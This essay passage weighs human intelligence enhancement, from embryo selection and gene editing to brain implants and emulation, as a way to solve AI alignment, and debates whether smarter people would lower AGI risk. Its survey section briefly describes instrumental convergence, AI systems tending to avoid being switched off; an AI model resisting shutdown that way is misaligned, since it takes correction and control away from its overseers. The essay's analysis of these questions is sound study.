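
Farmers produce large changes in animals by choosing which ones breed in every generation. A human generation takes 25 years or more, so ten rounds of selection would last until the 2270s. Laboratory-made eggs and sperm could shorten each round to months. Scientists would turn cells from the best embryo into eggs or sperm, combine these with sperm or eggs made from another good embryo, and choose the best of the resulting embryos. They would repeat this process and start a pregnancy only after the last round.

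Benson-Tilsen describes a version that doesn't use embryos. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, shuffles a person's two sets of chromosomes and passes on one mixed set. If scientists could trigger meiosis in a dish and keep the resulting cells growing, they could read the DNA of many cells, fuse the two best, and repeat the process. He estimates this could raise the score itself by more than 10 standard deviations in a few months, for very roughly $100,000.

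Raising the score by 10 standard deviations would raise the child's IQ by much less, because the score predicts IQ only weakly. A score that explains a ninth of the variation in IQ has a correlation of a third with it, so Benson-Tilsen divides the 10 by three and gets a gain of 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. His figure uses the score's accuracy among unrelated people. If the score explains only 4.9% of the variation, the figure Gusev gives for siblings, the correlation is 0.22 and the gain is 33 points.

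Both figures are well short of the 105 points he is aiming for, but they are averages, and individual children would vary because of factors the score leaves out. About one child in 60 would have an IQ of 180 or more if the average gain were 50 points, and about one in 1,500 if it were 33. A programme that produced a few thousand children would therefore probably produce at least one or two at von Neumann's level, and dozens on the more optimistic figure. Even if the method fell short of expectations, it would be far more productive than ordinary embryo selection.

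These calculations extrapolate far beyond the data. Geneticists build their scores from living people, hardly any of whom are more than 4 standard deviations from the average score, and nobody has ever had a score 10 standard deviations above it. Each variant may help a little in an ordinary genome, but a few thousand together might help less than the sum of their separate effects, or make the child ill. Animal breeders check for such problems by raising each generation. Repeated selection in a dish would skip the generations in between, so the combined effects would first be tested in a child.

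The biology is also unfinished. Katsuhiko Hayashi and colleagues in Japan produced fertile mice in 2016 from eggs grown entirely from stem cells, but only a few per cent of the embryos became pups. In 2024 a Kyoto group led by Mitinori Saitou grew human stem cells into early precursors of eggs and sperm, which did not complete meiosis. In 2025 researchers at Oregon Health & Science University instead put the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs whose own nuclei they had removed, then induced each egg to discard half of the chromosomes. They fertilised 82 eggs made this way. About 9% grew for the roughly six days needed before a clinic can transfer an embryo, and the embryos had the wrong chromosomes.

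Benson-Tilsen thinks the main bottleneck is a cell's epigenetic state, the pattern of chemical marks on its DNA that determines which genes are active. Eggs and sperm carry particular patterns, and an embryo that starts with the wrong ones usually dies or develops badly. A skin cell or cultured stem cell has the right genes but not the right marks, and nobody can yet reliably give a human cell the marks it would need. He calls this an open problem, and the laboratory results support that description.

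In SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, Herasight's Jonathan Anomaly names lab-made eggs as a priority, because each IVF cycle produces few embryos and this limits what selection can do. Hayashi estimated in 2025 that his laboratory was about seven years from making viable human eggs or sperm. A responsible team would then want to see several generations of healthy monkeys, and a macaque takes around four years to mature, so the mid-2030s is an optimistic date for the first child born this way.

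### Germline editing

Editing has a higher limit than selection in principle, because selection is limited to variants the parents have, while editing can add others.

In practice, a large gain in IQ would take many edits to an embryo, because most known variants shift IQ by a small fraction of a point. At a fifth of a point each, a gain of 50 points would take 250 accurate edits. Geneticists would also have to know which variants to change. A polygenic score can work with a marker that has no effect itself but sits close to a variant that does, because parents usually pass the two on together. Copying only the marker into an embryo would do nothing. If geneticists had the right variant for only half of the 250 edits, the child would gain 25 points.

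Editing also damages DNA. When Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University cut a single site in human embryos in 2020, many of the embryos lost part or all of the chromosome that was cut. Newer tools, called base editors and prime editors, change DNA without cutting through both strands and do much less harm. Even so, small risks add up over many edits. If each edit had a 1% chance of causing serious damage, an embryo with 250 edits would have only an 8% chance of avoiding it.

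Scientists can avoid much of this by editing stem cells instead of embryos. They can make the changes in a dish, read the cells' DNA and keep an undamaged cell. The best evidence that this works with many edits comes from pigs. In 2024 surgeons in Boston transplanted a kidney from a pig with 69 edits, which the company eGenesis had made in cells before cloning the animal. But 59 of the edits disabled copies of the same family of viruses, so a guide that found one copy could find the others. Variants for intelligence are in different places and would need different guides.

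Turning an edited human cell into a baby brings back the problem of epigenetic marks. Cloning is one solution, but it is very inefficient in primates. When Chinese scientists cloned macaques in 2018, they transferred 79 embryos and got two healthy babies. Lab-made eggs and sperm would be a better solution, so editing has to wait for much the same advance as repeated selection. Anomaly says that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away". Benson-Tilsen nonetheless writes that germline engineering, in which he includes both editing and repeated selection, "is the way that will work."

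### Waiting for the children

A child from an embryo selected in 2027 will be born in 2027 or 2028 and will be a 25-year-old researcher in about 2053. Exceptional children might be ready by about 2049, since von Neumann had his doctorate at 22 and the mathematician Terence Tao had his at 21. If the first children from repeated selection or heavy editing are born in 2036, they will be 25 in 2061.

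The researchers would then have to solve alignment. If that took them ten years, the date would be 2071.

Benson-Tilsen knows this is slow. He writes that humanity probably has the time, and that delaying AGI helps only if the delay ends with some way out. In the comments he is less optimistic and guesses that between zero and three generations remain before AGI kills everyone. One reader, who had spent a few years researching intelligence amplification before moving to AI alignment, agreed that germline engineering could do a lot but thought there was nothing like enough time for even one generation.

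A method that improved adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, and the volunteers could be researchers who already understood alignment. Unlike embryos, adults can also consent. But Benson-Tilsen thinks that someone who suddenly gained 30 IQ points might still need around ten years to master a new field.

### Gene editing in adults

*Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* (2023), by the pseudonymous writers GeneSmith and kman, is the top post on LessWrong's *Intelligence Amplification* page. It proposes sending gene editors into the brain to change many of the genetic variants associated with intelligence. GeneSmith turned to adults because he thought AGI would likely arrive before any enhanced child grew up.

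Benson-Tilsen estimates that editing adults' genes could raise intelligence by at most around 2 or 3 standard deviations, and calls that optimistic. An increase of that size would take a researcher's IQ from 150 to between 180 and 195. But he expects each edit to have a much weaker effect than in an embryo. A variant that influences how many neurons form before birth can do nothing for a woman of 35. Many other genes are no longer active by that age, the best periods for learning in childhood have passed, and many cells would never receive the edits.

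Doctors have begun to edit genes inside living patients. In 2025 a team in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with an editor designed for his rare mutation. The editor had to make one change in his liver, which is the easiest organ to reach because it takes up the fatty particles that carry the editor. The brain is much harder to reach because a barrier of tightly packed cells keeps out most large molecules in the blood. In the same year researchers used a virus to deliver editors to the brains of newborn mice with a severe neurological disease. They corrected up to about half of the faulty copies of the gene in the cortex, and the mice lived longer.

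That result is impressive, but it involved one edit, in newborn animals, to repair a single gene that was causing obvious harm. Enhancement would need hundreds of edits in billions of working neurons in adult humans. Nobody has shown that editing the adult brain makes a healthy person, or even a healthy mouse, more intelligent. Experiments in mice can't show whether enhancement would work in humans, because most of the human variants have no exact equivalent in mice.

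*FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification* argues that a key challenge for any method is having good reason to think it raises general intelligence at all. A large effect would at least be easy to confirm. A trial would need roughly 140 people in each of two groups to reliably detect a gain of 5 IQ points, but only a handful to detect a gain of 30. Getting to that trial would be difficult, because regulators would want strong evidence of safety before letting anyone inject gene editors into the brains of healthy people, and the first few rounds would probably produce no measurable benefit.

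Benson-Tilsen mentions two other biological methods for adults. One would use signalling molecules to restore a childlike capacity to learn, though he says he hasn't looked into it enough to know whether it makes sense. The other would transplant more than 100 million new neurons into the brain. The reader who had moved to alignment thinks this is even harder than it sounds, because damaged brains sometimes regrow the wrong connections, and badly connected neurons do more harm than missing ones.

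If gene editing in adults reached its first trials in the mid-2030s and worked quickly, the volunteers might be doing better research by about 2045, but such smooth progress would be surprising.

### Brain implants

Implants have produced the best results in people so far, though nearly all of those results involve restoring a lost ability. In 2023, Stanford researchers enabled a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly to produce 62 words a minute by decoding her brain signals as she tried to talk. Most people speak at around 150 words a minute. Better electrodes might close the gap, but she would then be limited by how fast she could think, as everyone else is.

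The closest result to an improvement in thinking comes from a 2018 experiment by Robert Hampson and colleagues. They recorded the pattern of activity in patients' hippocampus, a part of the brain that forms memories, when the patients remembered something correctly. They then stimulated the hippocampus with a similar pattern, and the patients' memory improved by about a third. The patients had epilepsy, which often impairs memory, so the stimulation may have partly repaired a fault. The task, remembering a picture seen a minute earlier, was also much simpler than the thinking needed to invent general relativity.

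Benson-Tilsen doubts that connecting a brain to a computer would help much with creative thought, because nobody knows what the computer should do with the signals or how to program it to have good ideas. He has more hope for connecting distant parts of one brain, or the brains of two people, because the neurons on both sides would already be able to use each other's signals. The long fibres that connect brain regions make up about half of the human brain, compared with a tenth in rodents, which suggests that communication between regions matters a great deal for intelligence.

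He thinks a major effect would need more than a million connections. Current implants provide fewer than 10,000, and their electrodes kill more neurons than they record. For several decades, the number of neurons that scientists could record at once doubled about every seven years. At that rate, reaching a million connections would take until the 2070s. If companies doubled the number every two years, it would take until about 2040. Linking two people might need a hundred times fewer connections, so scientists could try it much sooner. But it isn't clear that two linked people would solve problems they couldn't solve by talking.

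The same reader thinks brain-computer interfaces have a lot more potential than Benson-Tilsen allows. Neither can currently cite an experiment to support their view.

### Brain emulation

Soares has recommended emulation, also called uploading, instead of building AGI from scratch. Scientists would scan a brain, work out how each kind of neuron behaves, and simulate the brain on a computer. The emulation could work faster than the original brain, or engineers could copy it many times and test changes on it.

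Brain mapping has progressed quickly. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 600,000 times as many. The same year, a team from Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, which took up 1.4 petabytes. A map of a whole human brain at that resolution would take up nearly two million petabytes.

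A wiring diagram also shows the brain at only one moment. Benson-Tilsen's main objection is that scientists know something about what neurons do in less than a second, but very little about the slower processes that serious thinking depends on. Even for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons and whose wiring was published in 1986, simulations forty years later reproduce only some of its behavior.

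Another of Benson-Tilsen's readers thinks he is too pessimistic and cites the prediction market Manifold, which gave emulation a 48% chance by 2039. Someone replied that such markets are weak evidence about anything more than a year away, because traders prefer bets that pay out soon. The reply seems right, and emulation by 2039 would require faster progress on slow processes in neurons than published work so far suggests.

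Emulation would also be hard to combine with a ban, because an emulation of a capable person would itself count as AGI, even though engineers had copied it from a brain instead of training it. A law against AGI would need an exception for emulations, and inspectors would have to tell them apart from other AGI programs. Benson-Tilsen adds that even partial success could be a major advance towards AGI, because someone might learn enough about how the brain works to build a mind that isn't a copy of anyone's. The size of the skull limits how far the other methods can go, but it does not limit emulations.

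### The dates beside the AI forecasts

The table gives the earliest dates that seem defensible if everything goes well. The last column allows 25 years for a child to grow up and ten for an adult to retrain.

| Method | Possible gain in IQ points | First serious use | First useful researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | 3 to 7 | Already on sale | About 2053 |
| Repeated selection with lab-made eggs and sperm | 33 to 50, if scores hold far outside the normal range | Mid-2030s | About 2061 |
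| Germline editing | 25 to 50 for 250 edits | Mid-2030s | About 2061 |
| Gene editing in adults | Up to 30 to 45 | Mid-2030s | About 2045 |
| Brain implants | Unknown | About 2040 | About 2050 |
| Brain emulation | Unknown | 2039 at even odds, on a thin market | Soon after it works |

Forecasts of AGI vary nearly as much as these dates. In July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus estimated that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists, reported in June 2026 that its median expert expected AGI in 2050 if it arrives this century. The institute's definition is demanding, since the AI must outperform most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

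If AGI arrives on the date Metaculus forecasts, no method in the table would help without a ban. Even the adult methods, on their most optimistic schedule, would be more than ten years late. If AGI arrives on the experts' date, improved adults might have a few years to work, and children from embryos selected in 2027 would be finishing their doctorates, though they would be only a few points more intelligent than otherwise.

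Better AI tools could speed up some of this. One of Benson-Tilsen's readers was surprised that he hadn't suggested leaving the whole problem to near-future advanced AI. A narrow program, which a ban on AGI could allow, might well find the causal variants or design a safer gene editor. But it couldn't make children grow up faster, and surgeons would still have to wait to see whether an implant or an edited brain stayed healthy.

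Anyone relying on the strongest genetic methods therefore needs a ban lasting until about 2061, or about 2071 if the researchers take ten years. Only the adult methods could fit into the extra decade or two that Yudkowsky apparently expects from a ban, and no one has yet used them to make a healthy adult substantially more intelligent.

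## Whether smarter people would make AI less dangerous

Even if biologists could produce thousands of geniuses, and a ban held until they grew up, the geniuses might use their ability to build AGI. The mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen worked on AI risk at MIRI for seven years and concluded that neither he nor anyone else was yet smart enough to solve the problem, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* (2026). In November 2025 he explained in *HIA and X-risk part 1* why he expects enhancement to lower the risk from AGI. In a sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he listed every reason he could think of why it might raise the risk. He doesn't believe all of them, but says some give him "real pause".

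In the sequel, he assumes that anyone who wants enhancement can have it. He thinks offering it only to people of good character would be largely infeasible and ethically fraught, so his argument can't depend on selecting the right people to enhance.

### The reversal test

Benson-Tilsen's shortest argument uses an idea from *The Reversal Test* (2006), by Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord, who wanted to correct for people's preference for the way things are. They would ask anyone who thinks raising human intelligence would be bad whether lowering it would be bad too. Someone who says yes is claiming that the present level happens to be about the best one, and needs to explain that coincidence.

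Benson-Tilsen argues that raising human intelligence would probably reduce the risk from AGI. Making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce it, he says, and it isn't plausible that today's level is the safest. He admits that this isn't really a proof.

His first step is doubtful. If everyone since 1900 had been 20 IQ points less intelligent, perhaps nobody would be close to AGI today. Someone who thinks more intelligence always brings more danger doesn't have to claim the present level is best, so she passes the reversal test. Benson-Tilsen could reply that a less intelligent humanity would also have learned less about safety and would face the same danger later. That may be true, but it depends on whether intelligence speeds up safety research more than AGI research, which we can't learn from the reversal test.

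One can also pass the test by explaining why the present level is special. In the sequel, Benson-Tilsen suggests that society's ways of controlling dangerous technology have adapted to people of roughly today's ability. Tax inspectors, for instance, have long experience of how ordinary clever people cheat, but might be helpless against someone 50 points cleverer. This supports raising intelligence slowly more than it supports leaving it alone, because inspectors can also learn how cleverer people cheat.

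### Whether abundance would weaken the motive

People who want AGI usually point to the cures and wealth it could bring. Benson-Tilsen argues that if millions of human geniuses were already curing cancer and ageing, there would be less reason to risk building AGI and less public justification for it. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from If Anyone Builds It, and add that smarter people would be better at designing treaties and professional rules.

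In *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen (writing as TsviBT, 2026) put the argument to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum. David T replied that people are building AGI because they think they can, and because they expect it to be cheaper than the smartest humans, need less sleep and arrive much sooner. Benson-Tilsen answered that the hope of cures matters most when people discuss a global ban, because companies can currently say that somebody else would build AGI anyway. A ban would take away that excuse, and people who wanted to lift the ban would have to appeal to benefits such as curing cancer.

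This is a good answer, since the medical argument is the best one against a long ban. But it means abundance would help by keeping the public patient, which is a smaller benefit than persuading developers to stop. In *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, an August 2026 FAQ on genetic enhancement, Benson-Tilsen himself says the effect on AGI research is "presumably not very large", because many developers presumably want money, power or status. He suggests in the sequel that enhancement could even make AI companies speed up, for fear that enhanced people would replace or stop them, and that a government might do the same if a rival country were enhancing its citizens.

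### A race between safety and AGI

Benson-Tilsen also argues that good outcomes take more ideas than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. Making nuclear fuel melt down is likewise easier than getting usable power from it. He thinks an AI that wreaks havoc is much easier to build than one that benefits humanity, so a shortage of ideas mainly holds back beneficial AI, and extra brainpower should help beneficial AI more than the harmful kind.

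The main objection is that smarter people would also build AGI faster. A simple model shows when this matters. Suppose that making AGI safe takes *S* units of work and researchers complete *s* units a year, while building AGI takes *C* units at a rate of *c* a year. Safety is ready after *S*/*s* years and AGI after *C*/*c* years, so safety comes first only if

*S*/*s* < *C*/*c*.

If enhancement doubles both *s* and *c*, both dates come sooner but their order stays the same. Benson-Tilsen's surgeon example shows that *S* may be much larger than *C*. A larger *S* makes the problem harder, but it doesn't show that enhancement would raise *s* more than *c*.

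Smarter people would make AI less dangerous if safety research consisted mostly of thinking, while much of the time in AGI research went to waiting for chips and experiments. Suppose safety research would take 60 years, 54 of them spent thinking. If enhanced people think three times as fast, those 54 years shrink to 18 and the total falls to 24. If AGI research would take 20 years, 10 of them spent thinking, the same people would cut the total to about 13. The table combines these invented figures with a ban that halves the speed of AGI research.

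| What changes | Safety ready after | AGI ready after | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 years | 20 years | AGI |
| Both kinds of research go twice as fast | 30 | 10 | AGI |
| Ban only | 60 | 40 | AGI |
| Enhancement only, if AGI research is half thinking | 24 | 13 | AGI |
| Ban and enhancement, if AGI research is half thinking | 24 | 27 | Safety |
| Ban and enhancement, if AGI research is 90% thinking | 24 | 16 | AGI |

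With these numbers, neither a ban nor enhancement is enough alone, and the two together work only if AGI research depends less on thinking than safety research does. Benson-Tilsen gives reasons to doubt that this condition holds. He distinguishes "Red" research, which scales up proven ideas in big data centers, from "Blue" research, which looks for new ideas and needs only ordinary computers. He expects enhancement to speed up Blue research more, and Blue research is also harder to regulate. A ban that only limited chips would stop Red research but let Blue research continue. To keep *c* low, governments would also have to restrict the search for new methods, as MIRI's draft agreement does.

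This worry is also in tension with Benson-Tilsen's hope that enhanced children will grow up in time. In the FAQ he argues that today's AI gets most of its ability by copying skills from human data, and that nobody should be very confident that developers already have the ideas AGI needs. If he is right, AGI may be far enough off for the children to become researchers, but it would then depend on new ideas, which smarter people are good at finding. If he is wrong and bigger data centers are enough, smarter people would speed up AGI less, but without a ban it would arrive while the children were still at school.

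Extra intelligence may also help safety research less than it helps AGI research. AGI researchers can try many things at once, see quickly what works, and combine one new idea with dozens of older ones. In alignment, Benson-Tilsen writes, progress often means learning why a whole class of solutions fails, and each newcomer has to understand most of the known failures before searching elsewhere is useful. The work also takes patience and humility, and IQ predicts these less well than it predicts technical skill. He concludes that moderately clever people would mostly speed up AGI, and that alignment gains most from extremely clever people.

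The embryo selection sold today would therefore help the wrong side more. If every American child gained 5 IQ points, about 90,000 more children a year would have an IQ above 130, but hardly any would reach von Neumann's level.

In one respect, the model makes safety look too easy. *Differential intellectual progress*, an Alignment Forum article, points out that a safe AGI requires both AGI research and safety research, while an unsafe one requires only AGI research. Researchers who finished the safety work early would still have to build AGI before a careless rival did, or persuade the rival to use their method.

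Enhancement could be worthwhile even if it sped up AGI somewhat, provided it also helped people find a lasting way out of the danger sooner. Benson-Tilsen gives an example in which AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year. Finding the way out after 40 years instead of 50 would then improve humanity's chances by 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 5 percentage points. If enhanced people started work in year 30 and found the way out by year 40, they would cancel this gain only by raising the yearly chance of AGI to nearly 10% during that decade.

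### Whether majorities could restrain the few

Benson-Tilsen thinks that most people don't want anyone to build AGI, and that societies usually rely on strong majorities to regulate the few who break their norms. If only a few people could enhance themselves, they might escape this control, but if everyone could, the regulators would get smarter along with the people they regulate.

But regulation depends less on brilliant ideas. As Benson-Tilsen observes in the sequel, campaigners have to explain the danger to one official after another, and voters need time to get used to it. Most of the people involved would already be alive and would never get much enhancement. In the table's second row, AGI arrives after 10 years instead of 20, so Congress has five two-year terms to act instead of ten. Regulators could fall so far behind that they lose control altogether, a problem he compares to policing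 pirated films.

His argument also depends on enhancement being widespread. Embryo selection is expensive, and even a free programme would take decades to change the average voter. In the first generation, enhanced people would be the small minority he worries about.

### What smarter people would choose to build

The order in the model can also change if enhanced people choose their work differently from today's researchers. Suppose 10,000 people work on AGI and 1,000 on safety, and enhanced people join them who do as much work as another 11,000. If the enhanced people split in the same proportions, both kinds of research double and the order stays the same. If the equivalent of 2,000 choose safety, safety research triples while AGI research grows 1.9 times, even though more than four-fifths of the new talent works on AGI.

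Benson-Tilsen expects a better split for several reasons. He thinks AGI would kill the people who built it, and that smarter developers would see this more easily, just as someone who understands exponential growth is afraid after the first thousand cases of a pandemic. He also thinks today's developers reassure themselves that their critics don't understand the technology. That would be much harder if there were many people who were plainly smarter and better informed than the developers, and nearly all of them told the developers to stop.

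He has another answer for people who say that society steers its smartest members into AGI research. He replies that this is terrible, and so hard to fix that doing so may require smarter people. This is partly circular, because those smarter people would have to resist being steered before they could fix the problem. He also doubts the sincerity of critics who believe society turns intelligence to bad ends but don't spend their time trying to improve society. But people can notice a problem without devoting their lives to it, and their motives don't affect whether they are right.

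People don't always stop when they see a danger, either. Many of the AI developers who signed *Pacing the Frontier* kept building the technology because they feared their rivals. Smarter developers would better understand both the danger and the competition, so they might keep building too.

A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* challenged this more directly. Assuming for the sake of argument that his IQ was 145, he estimated that 11 million people were smarter than him, which he later revised to about 6 or 7 million. He wrote that almost none of them are trying to do anything about the risk from AI, and gave the mathematician Terence Tao as an example. He concluded that intelligence adds surprisingly little to strategic competence, meaning the ability to see which problems matter most and act on them.

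The numbers don't quite support him. Benson-Tilsen's FAQ implies that roughly 3,000 people work on AI safety. If half of them came from those 6 or 7 million, a person in that group would have only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of working on it. The chance for everyone else would be about 1 in 5 million, so high intelligence would make this work over a thousand times more likely. The same is probably true of building AGI, though, and the model's result depends on which likelihood increases more.

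Benson-Tilsen replied tentatively, saying he was still thinking it through, that strategic competence, like wisdom or the ability to solve deep philosophical problems, requires high intelligence and other traits that nobody has identified. More intelligence would greatly help people who already had those traits, but would be a poor substitute for them. If one exceptional person in a thousand has them, a programme that produced 5,000 exceptional people would yield about five. The other 4,995 would need something to work on, and some would find AI interesting. In the sequel, he compares raising ability without wisdom to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control.

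### The little evidence there is

John von Neumann, whom advocates of enhancement often take as their model, helped design the atomic bomb, supported building the hydrogen bomb, and argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it could build up its own arsenal. He understood the dangers of nuclear weapons as well as anyone. His career is only one example, but it shows that an extraordinarily intelligent person can be eager to build dangerous technology.

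Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun dismisses the idea. All three are brilliant and know the subject thoroughly, so their disagreement probably doesn't come from differences in intelligence or knowledge.

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a 2025 paper and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to do the same things to achieve them, such as avoid being switched off. The experts who were least concerned about AI risk were also the least familiar with ideas like this. That fits Benson-Tilsen's hope that understanding leads to concern, but it may also be that people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

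People with good general judgement seem to worry less about AI than specialists do. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. But the superforecasters also gave AI only a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, against the specialists' 8.6%, and AI reached that standard in July 2025. Their general skill didn't carry over well to AI, so their low estimate of extinction risk is less reassuring.

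None of this measures what enhancement would change. Researchers could get closer by following people who scored exceptionally well on tests as children, as the American Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has done since 1971. They could record who went into AI and who chose to work on safety, then compare the highest scorers with those just below them. If the highest scorers chose safety more often, that would be some reason to expect enhanced people to do so too, although even those scorers would be much less intelligent than the people Benson-Tilsen wants to create.

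## What limits would make human improvement careful

Nobody knows how people much cleverer than von Neumann would behave, which is a good reason to be careful about creating them. A law could limit the size of an enhancement and specify how soon a larger one may follow, whether it must be reversible, who must consent, and who can get it. Imposing all of these limits at once would be hard because some of them conflict.

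### How far and how fast

Limiting the size of enhancements would keep enhanced people within the existing human range, or close to it. Benson-Tilsen sets a generous limit of seven standard deviations. In the overview of methods he wrote as TsviBT, he explains that changing the process that creates humans carries many risks, and that going further would add to them needlessly.

In *The principle of genomic liberty*, he argues that parents have a right to choose their children's genomes, but that governments could still forbid some choices. These include traits far outside the human range, such as a height of ten feet, which would make a man very ill and kill him. They also include large, untested changes, such as giving a child many genetic variants that no other human has. His own target, a child with an IQ of 205, is hard to place under these rules. The child would probably be cleverer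 than anyone who has ever lived, but every variant responsible could be one that healthy people already carry.

A limit on speed would make doctors wait for one group of children to grow up before they tried anything stronger. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* expected at least one lightly modified generation to reach adulthood with few problems before a second generation gained even 20 or 30 IQ points, and guessed that this would take about 50 years. Benson-Tilsen replied that with $200 million to $1 billion, scientists might have a strong method technically ready in five or ten years. He agreed that the children would then have to grow up and that few parents would use the method at first.

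Waiting would considerably delay the dates already given for heavy editing. If the first lightly edited children were born in 2036 and doctors watched them until they were 25, the strongly enhanced children would be born around 2062 and start research in 2087. If alignment took them ten years, they would finish in 2097 instead of 2071. Doctors could shorten the wait by 15 years by watching the first group only until age ten, but they would miss illnesses such as schizophrenia, which usually appears in the late teens or twenties.

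The first group would also have to be large, so a speed limit would protect later children by testing the method on thousands of earlier ones. If editing doubled the risk of an illness that normally affects 1% of people, researchers would need about 2,300 edited children, and as many unedited ones, to have a good chance of detecting the increase.

### Undoing it, agreeing to it and affording it

Edits made to an embryo can't be undone once the child has grown up, whereas a surgeon can switch off a brain implant. Bruce Levine, a gene-therapy researcher, warned of "irreversible consequences" in Gizmodo's *When Will Genetically Modifying Our Children Go Mainstream?* If a woman with one copy of each of 250 edits has children with a partner who has none, each child will inherit about 125 of them. Doctors could reverse the edits in her embryos only by intervening again. Embryo selection is much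 safer in this respect because it adds no variants that the parents didn't already have.

Parents can consent on behalf of an embryo, which can't consent for itself. ISCT (2025) reports that Levine, in opening remarks at a roundtable held by the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, treated the consent of later generations as the harder problem. Parents already make many irreversible choices for their children, including who the other parent will be. A rule that only consenting adults could be enhanced would exclude the genetic methods that look most powerful.

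*Human Dignity*, a review of a draft manifesto on human rights in the age of AI, describes principles that would require consent for enhancement but not limit its size. Nobody could alter a person's body without free and informed consent, where it was reasonable to seek it. Every person and community could choose anything from giving up modern technology to "embracing radical enhancement", though the reviewer points out that a person and her community might choose differently. These principles would let a volunteer go far beyond what a limit on size would allow, but it isn't clear whether they would let parents improve an embryo even slightly.

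Since children can't consent beforehand, Benson-Tilsen wants society to listen to them afterwards. If many grown children said they wished they didn't have a certain trait, later parents and perhaps governments could take that into account. He would therefore allow a ban on changes that left a child permanently unable to speak her mind, including extreme obedience. This is a sensible way to learn from mistakes, though the lessons would come about twenty years late. The testimony could also mislead, because a daughter whose parents chose a very contented disposition for her would probably complain little, whatever other traits they had chosen.

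Access is the limit that conflicts most with the others. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, notes that the price of embryo screening could increase inequality. Benson-Tilsen wants enhancement to be open to everyone once the expensive early stages are over. But a trial with a few thousand children can't be open to everyone, and once clinics sold a method to anyone who asked, it would be hard to make the next group wait.

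### Agar's case for moderate enhancement

These limits are mostly about safety, but the philosopher Nicholas Agar argued in his 2014 book *Truly Human Enhancement* that people should avoid very large enhancements even if they worked perfectly. According to *Weak transhumanism* (Brennan, 2023), Agar accepts some moderate enhancements, which improve important abilities to a level within or just beyond what is currently possible for humans. He rejects all radical enhancements, which take those abilities far beyond that level.

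Agar's main reason is that a radically enhanced person would lose touch with what she used to value. A mathematician might spend ten years proving a theorem and consider it her best work. After a radical enhancement, she understands the proof at a glance and it no longer interests her. If the same happened to most of her memories, he thinks, the change would in effect kill off her earlier self. A moderate enhancement might have let her prove the theorem in six years, and she would still be proud of it.

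Agar's other arguments concern people who are not enhanced. Radically enhanced people might have a higher moral status than ordinary people, and might treat them as we treat animals, such as by using them in medical tests. Their science might also become so advanced that unenhanced scientists would have to accept its conclusions without understanding them, which Agar regards as a loss of meaning. Officials deciding whether to end a ban on AGI would also have to rely on conclusions they didn't understand.

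Brennan thinks Agar has shown only that people shouldn't radically enhance themselves all at once. Under what he calls "weak transhumanism", a society would enhance itself moderately, wait until the new abilities had become normal, and then do it again. After enough generations, people would be radically enhanced by our standards, but nobody would have gone through a radical change.

One difficulty is that a child born late in the process would receive all of the earlier enhancements and the newest one together. Brennan responds that each new enhancement should be moderate compared with the person's own baseline, which doctors should measure from the age of two, and that some enhancements should take place before birth or in early childhood. A child born with an IQ of 205 has no earlier life to lose touch with, so Agar's argument about identity applies mainly to adult volunteers and hardly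 at all to embryos, who can't consent. His arguments about status and understanding apply to both.

Brennan admits that most transhumanists will be disappointed, because they are unlikely to live long enough to benefit. The slow pace would suit Yudkowsky and Soares even less, since at one standard deviation per 25-year generation, reaching Benson-Tilsen's target would take 175 years.

### Whether any line is arbitrary

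Transhumanists can reply that the present human range isn't special. It came from evolution, which doesn't select for welfare, and what is "currently possible" will change once people improve. If going from an IQ of 100 to 115 is acceptable, it is hard to see why going from 115 to 130 wouldn't be. Brennan's proposal depends on this reasoning, since the same definition of "moderate" permits every step.

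The best response is to set the limit where the evidence runs out, so that it isn't arbitrary. Doctors can study people with an IQ of 150, but not people with an IQ of 205. They could study each enhanced group as it grew up, and the limit could then move. Such a limit gives a reason to go slowly, but not to stop at any particular level, so it won't satisfy anyone who agrees with Agar.

### Value drift

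Even a safe enhancement might change what a person cares about. Benson-Tilsen thinks this danger, value drift, is much greater for brain emulation than for the other methods. The parts of the brain beneath the cortex matter especially for values, and they are more varied than the cortex, so they would be harder to copy accurately. Engineers would fill the gaps with whatever seemed to work, and the emulation might reason like the original person but have different values. Genetic methods and implants start from a normal human brain, and an edited child would also have a human childhood.

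A commenter on the overview by TsviBT objected that the hard part of alignment is raising intelligence while keeping preferences the same, and that this is just as much a problem for humans. Some evidence suggests that changing a brain can change the person. Brennan describes patients who received deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease. Some felt unlike themselves afterwards and wondered whether a new trait came from them or the device. He suggests that people who chose enhancement would be better prepared for such changes, and that advice from doctors, friends and family would help them adjust.

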